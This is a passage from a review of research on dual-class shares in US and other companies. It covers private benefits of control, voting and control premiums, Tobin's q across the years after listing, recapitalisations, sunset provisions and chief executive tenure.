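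The evidence on pay is mixed. In data for US companies from 2011 to 2022, dual-class companies gave their executives less equity-based pay than single-class companies did. A founder who already has a large holding may need fewer new shares as an incentive, so this finding does not directly contradict the 2009 result, which compared dual-class companies with one another. But it counts against a simple claim that dual-class companies overpay.

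A study by Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka, which Adams and Ferreira summarise, is harder to reconcile with the 2009 findings. It covers 142 single-class companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. In the three years after the switch, insiders' share of the equity fell by five percentage points while their share of the votes rose by thirteen, which should have increased the temptation to expand the company at other shareholders' expense. Yet where insiders sold at least 2% of the company's equity, profitability and capital spending rose relative to the industry, and the companies sold operations outside their main business.

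That study's explanation is that owners with most of their wealth in one company avoid risk, and become more willing to invest once they can sell some shares without losing control. About half the companies had new owners by 2004, and the buyers always paid the same price for both classes of share. Controllers therefore did not get a higher price for their own shares in these takeovers, though they might have received other benefits. These were mostly closely held companies that chose when to switch, so they may have switched when they saw good opportunities.

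### What buyers pay for votes and control

Other studies infer private benefits from market prices. Where both classes of a company's shares trade, the voting premium is the extra price investors pay for the class with more votes. Suppose a share with ten votes trades at $105 and a share with one vote at $100, and both have the same claim on profits. The nine extra votes are worth $5, so ten votes are worth $5.56, and the claim on profits is worth the other $99.44 of the $105. The ten votes add 5.6% to the value of the claim.

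The economist Luigi Zingales developed a general version of this calculation. If *P*A is the price of the high-vote share, *P*B the price of the low-vote share, and *r* the low-vote share's votes as a fraction of the high-vote share's, the premium is

(*P*A − *P*B) / (*P*B − *rP*A)

In Zingales's theory, votes have value even to ordinary investors, who cannot set executive pay or choose suppliers, because rivals for control may one day bid for those votes. The rivals would pay more if control brought larger private benefits. Masulis and colleagues found that high-vote shares traded at an average premium of 3.6% and a median of 2.4% at US companies with two traded classes. The premium was higher where the chief executive's pay exceeded what the company's size, performance and other characteristics would predict. They found no reliable link between the premium and poor acquisitions, but had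 only 58 observations.

The other method uses sales of controlling blocks. Suppose somebody buys 40 million of a company's 100 million shares, enough for control, at $13.50 each. After the announcement, the other shares trade at $10. That price already reflects the gains or losses that all shareholders expect under the new controller. The buyer has therefore paid an extra $140 million, or 14% of the company's $1 billion market value, for something the other shareholders will not receive.

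Dyck and Zingales applied this method to 412 sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000 and found an average of 14%. Country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. The value can be negative because control can be a burden, especially at a company in financial trouble. The controller has a lot of money in one company and may face legal claims or damage to their reputation. The published version used 393 sales and found the same average, according to Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control*.

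*The value of corporate voting rights and control* (Nenova, 2003) instead used share prices at 661 dual-class companies in 18 countries, adjusting them for the chance of a takeover and for differences in dividends and ease of trading. According to the table in McGraw Hill's *Voting Rights*, the resulting value of control was 2.0% in the United States, 1.0% in Sweden, 9.6% in the United Kingdom, 29.4% in Italy, 36.4% in Mexico and −5.0% in Finland.

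The two methods give similar estimates for many countries but very different ones for some. Sales of control gave 65% for Brazil and 2% for Australia, while share prices gave 23% for both. Dyck and Zingales say the estimates differ because only certain kinds of company have two traded classes.

The link between control premiums and the law is clearer than any one country's figure. Dyck and Zingales found lower premiums in countries with stronger legal rights for minority shareholders and better law enforcement. Buyers from countries with weak investor protection also paid more for control, which is consistent with their expecting to take more from the company. But premiums were also lower in countries with high newspaper circulation, good tax compliance and strong competition between companies. When the tests included all these factors together, newspaper circulation and tax compliance mattered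 most. Tax inspectors, like minority shareholders, want to know a company's true income, so an inspector who disallows underpriced sales to a controller's offshore company also protects those shareholders. Countries with good courts often have good newspapers and tax offices too, so it is hard to separate their effects. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, found that control premiums had fallen by 1999–2007 but still depended on investor protection.

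### What a voting premium can and cannot measure

A vote is a right that its owner can ignore, so it should never have a negative value. Bigelli and Croci argue that when even a country's average premium is below zero, as Finland's was, the method must be measuring something besides the value of a vote. *The Voting Premium* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2026) reviewed 40 studies and found that 27 reported negative premiums for at least some companies. The size of the premium also depends heavily on the method. Studies that compared the market prices of two share classes found an average premium of 23%, while those that used the fees for borrowing shares before a vote found 0.02%.

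Levit and colleagues offer a theory to explain these results. In their model, a large shareholder without a majority and many small shareholders are about to vote on a proposal. The large shareholder can influence the result by buying shares, partly because it gains votes and partly because the investors who disagree most are the most willing to sell. The voting premium reflects what one more vote is worth to the large shareholder, after allowing for the purchase's effect on the share price.

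In this model, the premium is a poor guide to power or conflict. The large shareholder's power is greatest once it has enough votes to decide the result, but another vote is then worth nothing and the premium is zero. If small shareholders also like where the large one is taking the company, they hold out for a higher price, which can make the premium negative. In some cases, a higher premium goes with better results for small shareholders too.

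The model leaves out controlling shareholders, so it does not directly describe a company whose founder has a majority. But the point about the last vote applies even more strongly there. An outsider who buys a few super-voting shares in such a company cannot change any result, and may see no prospect of a contest for control. Levit and colleagues note that past studies fit this pattern, often finding that votes were worth little where one holder had a majority. A low premium in the United States is therefore weak evidence that founders with secure control take little. Most super-voting shares do not trade, so many of the companies of greatest interest have no premium to measure.

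This criticism does not affect the four tests of pay, cash, acquisitions and capital spending, or the changes in cash, pay and investment after states restricted derivative suits, because none of these results use the voting premium. The link between high executive pay and the premium is less secure evidence because, as Adams and Ferreira point out, it is no longer clear that the premium measures private benefits. The same doubt applies to the finding that the premium rises as dual-class companies age. The rise could reflect larger private benefits, or closer votes as insiders sell shares.

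Yang and colleagues also report that a voting premium estimated from option prices rose when derivative suits became harder to bring. That result is open to the same criticism, and the premium between traded share classes did not change by a statistically significant amount.

Premiums on sales of control are stronger evidence, though still imperfect. A buyer who believes in a plan that other investors doubt might pay $13.50 for shares that others value at $10, without intending to take any private benefit. But it is hard to see why such optimism would be more common where courts are weak, or among buyers from countries that protect investors poorly. The pattern across countries is therefore better evidence of private benefits than the size of any single premium.

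### How much of this is lawful

Most of what these studies measure is lawful on its face, as is true of agency costs in general. Masulis and colleagues did not look for illegal acts in any of their four tests. The value investors put on a company's cash reflects all the waste they expect, legal or not, and the price of control can include the pleasure of being in charge as well as the proceeds of theft. None of these studies estimates what fraction of private benefits is unlawful.

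Dyck and Zingales think outright theft is rare and milder practices are more common. Suppose a controller's private company sells the listed company $500 million of parts a year at 3% above a fair price. The private company gains about $15 million a year, but honest experts could easily disagree about the fair price by more than 3%. A controller may also learn of a business opportunity through the listed company and pursue it through another company. Either could be a breach of duty, depending on the facts and who approved it, but outsiders would struggle to prove a breach.

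Deals of this sort between a company and its controller, known as related-party transactions, would be the most direct place to look for self-dealing. Adams and Ferreira's 2026 review describes no study that tests whether they are more common or less fair at dual-class companies. The best indirect evidence is the response to the laws that made derivative suits harder to bring. If all private benefits were safely legal, those laws should have changed little. But executives may also avoid lawful decisions that could attract a weak lawsuit, so the response does not prove that they had been breaking the law.

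## Firm value and how the effect changes as a company ages

If controllers take private benefits, investors should value their companies less. But secure control may also lead founders to build something more valuable, so the net effect could be positive or negative. Researchers usually measure it with Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. A company with $1 billion of assets and a market value of $1.5 billion has a q of 1.5. Because q reflects investors' expectations, a low figure may come from self-dealing, lawful waste or a weak product. It is also a poor way to detect fraud, since a founder who hides losses keeps q too high until investors find out.

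### Votes and equity in the 1995–2002 data

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, built the first comprehensive panel of US dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. Masulis and colleagues drew on it for their tests of pay and acquisitions. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. At roughly two in five companies, they held a majority of the votes but a minority of the equity.

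At a company with one vote per share, someone with 30% of the shares has 30% of both the cash-flow rights and the votes, so researchers can't tell which affects value. Dual-class shares separate the two. Gompers and colleagues found that Tobin's q was higher where insiders had more cash-flow rights and lower where they had more votes. Both results fit the view that controllers behave better when they bear more of the financial cost of their decisions.

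The effect of merely having dual-class shares was less certain. According to Adams and Ferreira's review of the study, dual-class companies had a lower q, but the difference was statistically significant only in a test that limits the influence of extreme values.

The researchers also tried to separate cause from correlation. They needed an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to choose dual-class shares but has no other connection with its value. They tried characteristics that companies had when they listed, such as being in the media industry or being named after a person. They dropped the media instrument because media companies had unusual values of q for other reasons. Adams and Ferreira see the same problem with names, because a company named after a person often still has a founder or family involved, which can affect value directly. The instruments may also have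 been poor predictors of which companies chose dual-class shares.

With these instruments, the estimated effects were similar in size but less certain. The result for votes lost nearly all its statistical significance, while the result for cash-flow rights mostly kept it. The most useful comparison is among companies where insiders had a majority of the votes but not of the equity, because insiders had secure control of all of them. Among these companies, q was also higher where insiders held more equity, although the result was statistically significant in only three of five versions. Adams and Ferreira note that the benefit of a larger equity stake is the only finding that holds under every method in the study. This gives some support to the suspicion that small equity stakes, rather than extra votes, explain much of the evidence on pay and acquisitions.

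### Why a low value need not mean low returns

According to Adams and Ferreira, Gompers and colleagues also checked whether dual-class shares earned unusual returns and found no reliable difference. This is consistent with the results on value. Suppose two companies each produce $100 million a year and investors want an 8% return. If the first company's controller takes no private benefits, it is worth $1.25 billion. If investors expect the second company's controller to take $20 million a year, it is worth $1 billion. Shareholders in both earn 8%, even though the second company is worth a fifth less to them.

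Returns differ when events surprise investors. If the controller turns out to take only $10 million a year, the second company's value rises to $1.125 billion and its shareholders gain 12.5%. It would look like a strong investment, even though it would still be worth less than it would be without the controller's private benefits. The 1990s IPOs that Smart and colleagues studied fit this account, since they sold at a discount but their later returns were not abnormally low.

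Defenders of dual-class shares often cite returns. Corporate Board Member's *In Defense Of Dual Class Shares* (2025) reports a study from Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute that found 244 companies with two or more share classes beat single-class companies in the Russell 3000 index over five and ten years. This is evidence against any claim that investors in dual-class shares generally did badly, but much weaker evidence that unequal votes caused the success. An index drops companies that fail or shrink, so if the study used recent members and measured their past returns, it left out many companies that did badly. The article's list of strong performers also includes Visa, which has several share classes but no controlling founder.

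Higher returns can also compensate shareholders for risk. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Anderson and colleagues in which outside shareholders in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in single-class companies without family control. Shareholders in the few dual-class companies without a controlling family earned no such premium, and those in family-controlled single-class companies earned a smaller one. Anderson and colleagues think investors demand the extra return because a family might exploit them. The families might instead have managed their companies better than investors expected, and returns alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

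### Valuation in the years after listing

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, studied 8,277 US companies that listed between 1980 and 2019, of which 695 had dual-class shares. When they listed, the dual-class companies were larger, older and more indebted than the others, and they spent less on research. These differences affect q whatever the voting structure, so simple averages reveal little about the effect of dual-class shares. The dual-class companies had a lower average q in every year after listing, whereas Kim and colleagues found that the average q of dual-class companies was 0.28 higher, using data that run from 1971 to 2022 and include companies that became dual-class after listing.

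To make a fairer comparison, Cremers and colleagues tried to match each dual-class company with a single-class company in the same industry that had listed within two years of it and had between half and twice its assets. If several companies qualified, they chose the one with the closest profitability. They found matches for 563 dual-class companies, which had an average q of 3.20 at the end of the year in which they listed, compared with 2.81 for their matches.

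They then tracked the gap over time in both the matched pairs and the full sample, adjusting for size, profitability, debt, research spending and other factors.

| Years since listing | Difference in q, full sample | Difference in q, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First year-end | about 0.2 higher | 0.3 higher |
| 2–4 | about 0.2 higher | 0.1–0.2 higher |
| 5–6 | 0.2 higher, then 0.1 | about 0.1 higher |
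| 7–8 | lower | lower |
| 9 and over | about 0.15 lower | about 0.2 lower |

The year the gap reverses is uncertain. In two of three further checks, Cremers and colleagues found a discount only from the ninth year.

The early premium came almost entirely from dual-class companies with young founders in senior positions. Where the founder was 49 or younger at listing, q was about 0.57 higher over the first six years than at single-class companies without a founder in management. Dual-class companies with older founders had no reliable premium, and neither did single-class companies with founders. By years seven and eight, the companies with young founders had lost more than their entire premium. This pattern fits Goshen and Hamdani's argument about founders' visions, if those visions lose value with time. It also fits a simpler explanation, that investors are too enthusiastic about young founders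 at first and later correct themselves.

Cremers and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a growing wedge between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity. The wedge averaged 15 percentage points in the listing year and 23 points eight years later, as venture capitalists sold their high-vote shares and companies issued more low-vote ones. Relative to single-class companies, q fell by about 0.5 at companies where the wedge had grown, and by about 0.2, which was not statistically significant, at those where it had not. Overenthusiasm alone doesn't easily explain why the fall should depend on the wedge.

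This study still compares companies that chose different structures. A company in high demand among investors may be able to list at a high price and also insist on unequal votes. Its q would then fall as investors' enthusiasm faded, whatever its voting structure. Cremers and colleagues found similar sales growth in both groups over the first three years, at 42% and 40% a year. This makes a large difference in prospects less likely but does not rule out a difference in investors' enthusiasm. The sample also changes over time. Of 497 dual-class companies with ownership data at listing, only 199 were still in the sample with unequal votes eight years later.

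### Companies that switched

Kim and colleagues avoid some of these problems by following companies that changed their voting structure after listing. Their tests of value use 186 recapitalisations and 224 unifications, in which a dual-class company moved to one share, one vote. They compare the change in each company's q with the change over the same years at companies in its industry that did not switch. If q rose by 0.25 at the company that switched and by 0.04 at the others, the estimated effect would be 0.21. This calculation removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, such as a famous founder or a permanently better product.

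The figure of 0.21 is the estimate for the year of a recapitalisation, equivalent to about $210 million of extra market value for a company with $1 billion of assets. The gain largely lasted for five years, then shrank, and had essentially gone by the tenth year. Before the recapitalisation, q had moved in much the same way in both groups, so the companies were not simply recapitalising after an unusual rise in value.

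Innovation followed a different course from q. Kim and colleagues measured it by how often later patents cited a company's own, and found a lasting increase after recapitalisation. Most of the increase came from companies that had not previously produced cited patents. After unification, cited patents fell and stayed lower, while q fell at first and later recovered.

These results match the hold-up model. They are also evidence against the alternative that dual-class shares merely attract founders who become entrenched slowly. The model implies that such founders would make less effort and divert less, but the rise in patents suggests more effort, and investment at companies with weak sales suggests more diversion. Among companies more than 12 years old, those with dual-class shares changed their capital spending less in response to their opportunities than single-class companies did, which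 Kim and colleagues interpret as reluctance to shrink what the founder had built. Younger companies showed no such difference.

The effects on q were also larger in industries whose equipment and workers are hard to use elsewhere, where the hold-up problem should be worst. But the increase in patents after recapitalisation was not concentrated in those industries, although the model suggests it should have been.

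Share-price reactions to the announcements also varied with age. When a company aged 12 or younger announced a recapitalisation, its shares gained an average of 2.9% relative to the market over seven trading days. Shares in older companies did 3.5 percentage points worse, losing about 0.6%. This may explain why Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka found an average reaction close to zero in their study of recapitalisations. According to Adams and Ferreira, that study also found no significant change in q, so the gain of 0.21 does not appear in all the research.

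The evidence on unifications is less consistent. Kim and colleagues found that q fell afterwards relative to companies that stayed dual-class. Cremers and colleagues found that it rose by an average of 0.14 in the year of unification, but they did not compare this with the change at other companies. In Smart and colleagues' sample of 1990s IPOs, 37 companies unified within five years, and their shares earned abnormal returns of 5% to 6% around the event. Age seems to matter for unifications too, as Kim and colleagues found that the market reaction was 5.2 percentage points better at companies over 12 years old than at younger ones.

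Companies still choose whether to switch. A founder about to begin a long research programme might seek more votes to protect it, and the patents would then have come from the programme. Similar trends before the switch cannot rule this out, because the programme had not yet begun. Recapitalisations also need shareholders' approval, so the data omit those that shareholders rejected.

To reduce the problem that companies choose their own share structure, Kim and colleagues used the New York Stock Exchange's old ban on unequal votes. Between 1980 and September 1986, companies on the American Stock Exchange (Amex) and Nasdaq could switch to dual-class shares, while companies on the New York exchange officially could not. The researchers compared 22 companies that switched with similar New York companies and found that q rose by about 0.28. This supports the main estimate, but the sample is small,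 and these companies also chose to switch. Many of the New York companies might not have wanted dual-class shares even if allowed to have them. In 1984, the New York exchange also informally stopped expelling companies that broke the ban, which left it weak for the last two years of the test.

The innovation results may also be sensitive to method. According to Adams and Ferreira's summary, an earlier version of this project, Kim and Michaely (2019), found that dual-class companies became less innovative relative to others as they aged. The 2026 version compares each company with its own past and finds that innovation rises faster after listing at dual-class companies than at others. The later method better removes fixed differences between companies, but the reversal is a reason not to treat the patent result as settled.

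### When the rules change for everyone

A rule change by a regulator or legislature affects companies whether or not they would have chosen it. Lel, Netter and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, studied 13 decisions by US exchanges, Congress, the SEC and the courts, made in the 1980s and in 1990, about whether listed companies could have shares with unequal votes. The decisions included the adoption and defeat of the SEC's Rule 19c-4.

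Investors generally seemed to prefer equal votes. Over three events that made dual-class shares more likely on the New York Stock Exchange, the shares of companies listed there lost a risk-adjusted total of 0.8%. Over the events affecting companies on Amex and Nasdaq, share prices moved in favour of equal votes by a total of 3.9%. The reaction favoured equal votes in 11 of the 13 events, but it was statistically significant in only five. Investors did not react significantly when the SEC proposed or adopted Rule 19c-4, or when a court struck it down.

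Investors' preference for equal votes was weaker at companies that spent heavily on research or held patents, and stronger at those with few institutional investors monitoring management. There was no reliable reaction at companies within a year of their IPO. Lel and colleagues conclude that investors saw unequal votes as a danger mainly at mature or poorly supervised companies, and less so where managers needed freedom to innovate.

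Lel and colleagues also claim that losing the option of dual-class shares did long-term damage. Compared with similar companies on the New York Stock Exchange, those on Amex and Nasdaq cut research spending by about an eighth of the average level between 1981–1983 and 1984–1990, and their ratio of market value to book value fell by 0.18. The timing makes this the weakest part of the study. The SEC did not adopt Rule 19c-4 until July 1988, more than halfway through the later period, and the court struck it down in June 1990. Kim and colleagues treat companies on Amex and Nasdaq as free to recapitalise until September 1986, more than a third of the way through that period. Much of the decline that Lel and colleagues attribute to a ban may therefore have happened before the ban began. Small companies, which were more common on those exchanges, could also have done badly during the decade for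 other reasons.

*Dual-class shares, external financing needs, and firm performance* (Nesch, 2015) used another natural experiment, a change in Swiss law that affected how many companies had dual-class shares. It found that the structure neither helped nor harmed performance on average, but improved it at companies that needed outside finance and worsened it at those that did not. Nesch's explanation is that a controller who must return to investors for money has a reason to treat them well, whereas a founder whose company already produces all the cash it needs does not. If so, a company's age could matter partly because mature companies need less outside money.

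Belgium went further and abolished dual-class shares in 1934. Adams and Ferreira describe a study of this period by Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof. In 1930, dual-class companies made up half the value of the Belgian stock exchange. The exchange then began to mark their names with one asterisk if they had been dual-class from the start and two if they had switched later. Shares in the companies that had switched fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose when parliament abolished the structure. Shares in companies that had been dual-class from the start did not react to the asterisks and fell slightly at the abolition.

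This suggests that investors minded dual-class shares more when a company had adopted them late. But all the companies faced the same news on the same days, and Adams and Ferreira point out that the study does not adjust for their share prices moving together. This can make a result look more certain than it is. It is also unclear whether a 1920s company that switched late resembles an aging technology company today.

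### Whether the average effect is known

Adams and Ferreira reviewed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that it did not show that separating votes from equity destroys value. In their 2026 review they reach much the same conclusion and call the literature on value "inconclusive". They stress that few studies deal convincingly with the fact that companies choose their own share structure, and that results change with the kind of company in the sample. Results from the family and media companies of the 1990s may be a poor guide to software or rocket companies.

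Adams and Ferreira's verdict is sound on whether dual-class shares raise or lower value on average. Some estimates of the average effect are positive and others negative, and there may be no single effect to find if the structure helps some companies and harms others. The case that the effect worsens as a company ages is stronger, because this pattern appears in valuations after listing, in recapitalisations and in reactions to announcements. Adams and Ferreira discuss the 2019 version of the work on recapitalisations but not the 2026 version, which has the stronger design.

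These studies are not fully independent, because Cremers and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both built their data partly on the list Gompers and colleagues compiled. The results also differ on how much relative value dual-class companies lose as they age. In the matched pairs, dual-class companies fall to a discount after seven to nine years. After a recapitalisation, the gain merely disappears by the tenth year. In a simpler comparison across all companies, Kim and colleagues found that the premium shrank so slowly that a significant discount appeared only around 50 years after listing.

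### Sunset provisions

If founder control helps a young company but harms it later, one solution is for that control to expire. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed this in 2017, and Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, took up the proposal the following year. They argued that founders' special contribution fades as the company matures, and that their incentives weaken as they sell shares. As Cremers and colleagues describe the proposal, outside shareholders would vote after a set number of years on whether to keep unequal voting rights. If they voted no, every share would then carry one vote.

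Supporters want this written into the charter at the start because controllers seldom give up their votes later, when they would receive little of the gain in the company's value if their stake was small. Cremers and colleagues found that about 18% of dual-class companies merged their share classes into one within nine years of listing. The rate peaked in years four to six, then fell at about the age when the average discount appeared.

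Even that 18% overstates how often founders give up control. According to Adams and Ferreira, Field and Lowry found that 30% of carve-outs from parent companies unified within five years, versus 6% of comparable dual-class companies that were not carve-outs.

Many companies with unequal votes have some kind of sunset provision. According to ISS Corporate Solutions' *Dual Class Share Structures*, the proportion that have one rose from 31% in 2015 to 68% in 2022 among the smaller companies in the Russell 3000, those outside the S&P 1500. Among the largest companies, those in the S&P 500, it rose from 22% to 47% by 2021 and then fell back.

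Few of these sunset provisions set an early date. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large US investors, accepts unequal votes for up to seven years after listing. ISS Corporate Solutions found that no sunset provision in the S&P 1500 met that standard. Among the smaller companies, only about one in ten provisions did, so roughly 7% of those companies with unequal votes had a sunset within seven years. Most provisions take effect when the founder leaves management or the board, which could be decades away and is largely the founder's decision. Adams and Ferreira report research by Aggarwal and colleagues showing that founder-controlled companies are less likely than other dual-class companies to accept sunsets based on time or ownership.

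Cremers and colleagues support a vote by outside shareholders, but no sooner than seven years after listing, because the average discount they found appears only then. However, an average discount at year seven does not mean that most companies would gain from unifying their share classes that year, and in some of the study's checks the discount appeared later. A vote suits these differences between companies better than automatic conversion, because shareholders can keep the structure where they think it still helps. Ahn, Fisch and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Governance*, tested the length of a sunset differently, by adding "synthetic sunsets" to a stock index of dual-class companies.

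Kim and colleagues object that sunsets may do harm long before they take effect. In their model, an early sunset reduces a founder's initial effort, and they offer some evidence for this. q fell when companies without a sunset provision unified their share classes, but did not measurably change when companies with one did. Kim and colleagues suggest that founders facing a sunset had made less effort from the start, so there was less to lose when their control ended.

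Investors' expectations could produce the same result. If a charter specifies when unequal votes will end, the share price should already reflect it, so q need not change on the day. Companies that accept a sunset may also differ in other ways, perhaps because their early investors were strong enough to demand one or because the founder already planned to leave. And since most sunset provisions depend on the founder's departure, comparing companies with and without them reveals little about the effect of a fixed date. It would be better to test whether founders with time-based sunsets produce less in the early years, before the sunset arrives, which the comparison of unifications does not measure.

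Even if the objection is right, its force depends on when the sunset takes effect. Suppose a founder expects the same private benefit every year and discounts the future at 10% a year, so that $110 next year is worth $100 today. Benefits after year seven then make up 51% of the value the founder expects at listing, and benefits after year fifteen make up 24%. In the model the benefits grow with time, so the later years' share would be larger. A sunset after fifteen years would still remove much less of the founder's incentive than one after seven, but outside shareholders would remain under the founder's control for eight more years.

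## Whether super-voting founders are harder to remove

Chief executives of dual-class companies do not clearly stay in office longer than those at other companies, although the argument for sunset provisions assumes that founders with super-voting shares stay in charge for as long as those shares let them. Average tenure does not show whether anyone could have removed a founder who wanted to stay, whether leaders lose their jobs over poor results or misconduct, or whether outside shareholders have any influence.

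### How long chief executives stay

Adams and Ferreira examined 920 companies that were still in their data seven years after listing. Among the 134 dual-class companies, the proportion with a founder as chief executive fell from 47% to 35% over those seven years. Among the 786 single-class companies, it fell from 40% to 27%. Dividing the later proportion by the earlier one gives a probability of 0.75 that a founder at a dual-class company was still chief executive at the end of the period, compared with 0.67 at a single-class company. This slightly overstates how many individuals stayed, because it also counts companies where one founder succeeded another.

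However, they also found that among chief executives who were in office at the IPO and have since left, those at dual-class companies left sooner, an average of 3.95 years after listing compared with 4.66 years at single-class companies.

The second comparison is subject to censoring, meaning that the data end before some people have left. A company that listed in 2021 can contribute a departure after two years but not one after ten. Three-quarters of the dual-class companies listed in 2013 or later, compared with about half of the single-class ones, so short tenures are overrepresented in the dual-class average. The seven-year figures are subject to survivorship bias. They leave out companies that failed or were acquired, as well as all recent listings, and the founders of the remaining companies may have been unusually successful.

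When Adams and Ferreira kept only companies that listed by 2015, the order reversed. Chief executives who had left dual-class companies had served 5.61 years, against 5.21 at single-class companies. The gap was wider for founders, at 7.54 years against 6.00, but the dual-class figure comes from only 35 people. The cutoff is also arbitrary and removes most of the recent dual-class listings.

Their best estimate includes every company for as long as the data cover it. Suppose 100 chief executives start and 10 leave in the first year. Another 30 then drop out of the data because their companies listed only a year ago. If 6 of the remaining 60 leave in the second year, the estimated chance of lasting two years is 90% of 90%, or 81%. Adding up these chances over ten years gives the time a chief executive can expect to spend in office during the first decade.

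| Measure | Single-class | Dual-class |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a founder is still chief executive after seven years | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Average years to departure, all chief executives who left | 4.66 | 3.95 |
| The same, companies listed by 2015 | 5.21 | 5.61 |
| Expected years in office out of the first ten, all chief executives | 6.53 | 6.24 |
| Expected years in office out of the first ten, founders | 7.12 | 7.25 |

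The difference for founders in the last row is about seven weeks, with a margin of error from six months less at dual-class companies to nine months more, so a large average effect over the first decade is unlikely. Founders of either kind of company could expect to serve 1.12 years longer than other chief executives. Because dual-class companies more often have a founder in charge, a casual observer could easily mistake the longer tenure of founders in general for an effect of super-voting shares.

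These estimates stop at ten years, while critics worry most about control that lasts for decades. Adams and Ferreira found only 21 dual-class founders, Mark Zuckerberg among them, who were still chief executive at least 11 years after listing. Eight remained under observation at year 15, too few for a useful comparison.

### Fewer takeovers at dual-class companies

Aran, Broughman and Pollman's *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (2025) followed 79 US venture-backed companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 with high-vote shares for insiders, and matched each with two single-class companies of similar size, age and industry. By July 2025, chief executives had a median tenure after the IPO of 5.6 years at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. The study counts the sale of a company as the end of its chief executive's tenure, whereas Adams and Ferreira generally treat the tenure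 as censored, meaning that it lasted at least until the sale but its end was not observed.

Takeovers explain the gap. Buyers acquired 15% of the dual-class companies and 31% of the single-class ones while the original chief executive was in office. Other departures, apart from deaths and illness, occurred at almost the same rate, 7.0% a year at dual-class companies and 7.6% at single-class ones.

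Aran and colleagues conclude that dual-class shares do not noticeably protect chief executives from replacement within the company. But a takeover is one of the main ways to replace a leader whom the board will not dismiss, so fewer takeovers at dual-class companies could also entrench their leaders. A founder also has more to lose from a sale, which ends both the job and the extra votes, than from stepping down and keeping the shares. Alternatively, companies that hope to attract a buyer may prefer to list with equal votes, in which case dual-class shares would not themselves reduce takeovers.

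The study also found that the median chief executive lasted 4.3 years at dual-class companies with a time-based sunset and 6.6 years at those without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sunsets were due an average of 9.6 years after listing. Only seven of the 37 companies with one reached the date with their original chief executive still in place, so few of the sunsets could have ended that executive's protection.

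### Whether poor results cost leaders their jobs

Long tenure would be less worrying if companies still replaced leaders who did badly. Smart and colleagues studied this among companies that listed in the 1990s. In a 2006 draft, they reported that 58% of dual-class companies and almost 62% of single-class ones changed chief executive within five years. After they allowed for size, venture backing and other differences, the chance of a change was about 6.5 percentage points lower at dual-class companies.

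Single-class and dual-class companies differed more in the circumstances of chief executives' departures than in the number of departures. When a chief executive left a single-class company without a takeover, the shares had trailed the market by an average of 16.8% since the IPO. Shares in dual-class companies showed no unusual fall before such departures. Before takeovers, returns were very poor at dual-class companies and normal at single-class ones. Smart and colleagues suggest that single-class boards replaced weak leaders themselves, while dual-class companies kept them until a buyer offered enough for the controller to sell.

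Aran and colleagues found no such difference in their newer sample. They ranked companies by the previous year's share return relative to their industry. Across both groups combined, the chance of losing the chief executive was about 18% a year in the worst-performing fifth and 4–5% in the best. The link between returns and departures was about equally strong in the two groups, and at dual-class companies it remained when the researchers excluded takeovers.

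They then estimated how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well. The method assumes that departures among the best performers have nothing to do with poor results. At dual-class companies, the departure rate was 4.1% a year among the best performers and 11.2% overall. After a small correction for people who would have left for both reasons, poor results accounted for 66% of departures at dual-class companies, compared with 59% at single-class companies.

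This comparison is very imprecise. The margin of error on the seven-point gap runs from 46 points lower at dual-class companies to 56 points higher, so dual-class shares could still give leaders a lot of protection. Which group has the higher estimate also depends on the measure of performance. With share returns that are not adjusted for industry, the estimates are 43% for dual-class companies and 59% for single-class ones. There is good evidence that poor results make a change of leader more likely at recent venture-backed dual-class companies, but only weak evidence on whether the effect is as large as at other companies.

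Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Most dual-class companies in the 1990s did not have venture capital investors, who often keep board seats and large blocks of votes after an IPO. Aran and colleagues found that chief executives left more often where those investors held more votes, but did not find a closer link between departures and performance. Smart and colleagues also looked only at returns before a chief executive left. The later study's test was fuller because it also included companies that did equally badly but kept their chief executive.

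Share price reactions weakly suggest that dual-class leaders are harder to replace. In the later sample, shares in dual-class companies rose by an average of 3.9% in the three days around the announcement of a leader's departure, while shares in single-class companies fell by 3.2%. If super-voting shares delay a change until the need is obvious, investors should welcome it more. But the departing dual-class leaders were more often founders, and investors generally reacted better to founders' exits. The difference between dual-class and single-class companies was also only marginally significant.

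### Dismissal for misconduct

None of these three studies isolates dismissal for misconduct. Aran and colleagues used press reports to classify departures, but their categories are takeovers, bankruptcy, poor performance, retirement or a new opportunity, illness and death. Smart and colleagues found that news reports seldom gave a reason, so they could not separate disciplinary departures from routine ones. Adams and Ferreira recorded when a chief executive left but did not record the reason.

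Performance is a poor substitute for misconduct, because undiscovered fraud inflates share returns and Tobin's q, and a chief executive who harasses staff may run a profitable company throughout. If the share price falls once a scandal becomes public, the study would attribute the departure to poor returns. The departures that Aran and colleagues link to performance therefore probably include some dismissals for misconduct, but nobody can tell how many.

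A direct test would compare how often and how quickly leaders lost their jobs after known misconduct at companies with and without super-voting founders. The cases would need to be similarly serious, since a founder whom nobody can dismiss might keep the job after an offence that would end another executive's career. The test would also need to allow for differences in detection, because if compliant directors fail to investigate a controller, the worst cases of protection may never enter the data.

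### Why averages do not show that a controller can be removed

Most chief executives of dual-class companies lack voting control. In Aran and colleagues' sample, only 11 of 79 had a majority of the votes just after the IPO. The median chief executive had 18%, and venture capital investors together usually had more. Directors could dismiss many of the chief executives without a majority, much as they could at a single-class company, and the average for dual-class companies mostly reflects these executives' departures.

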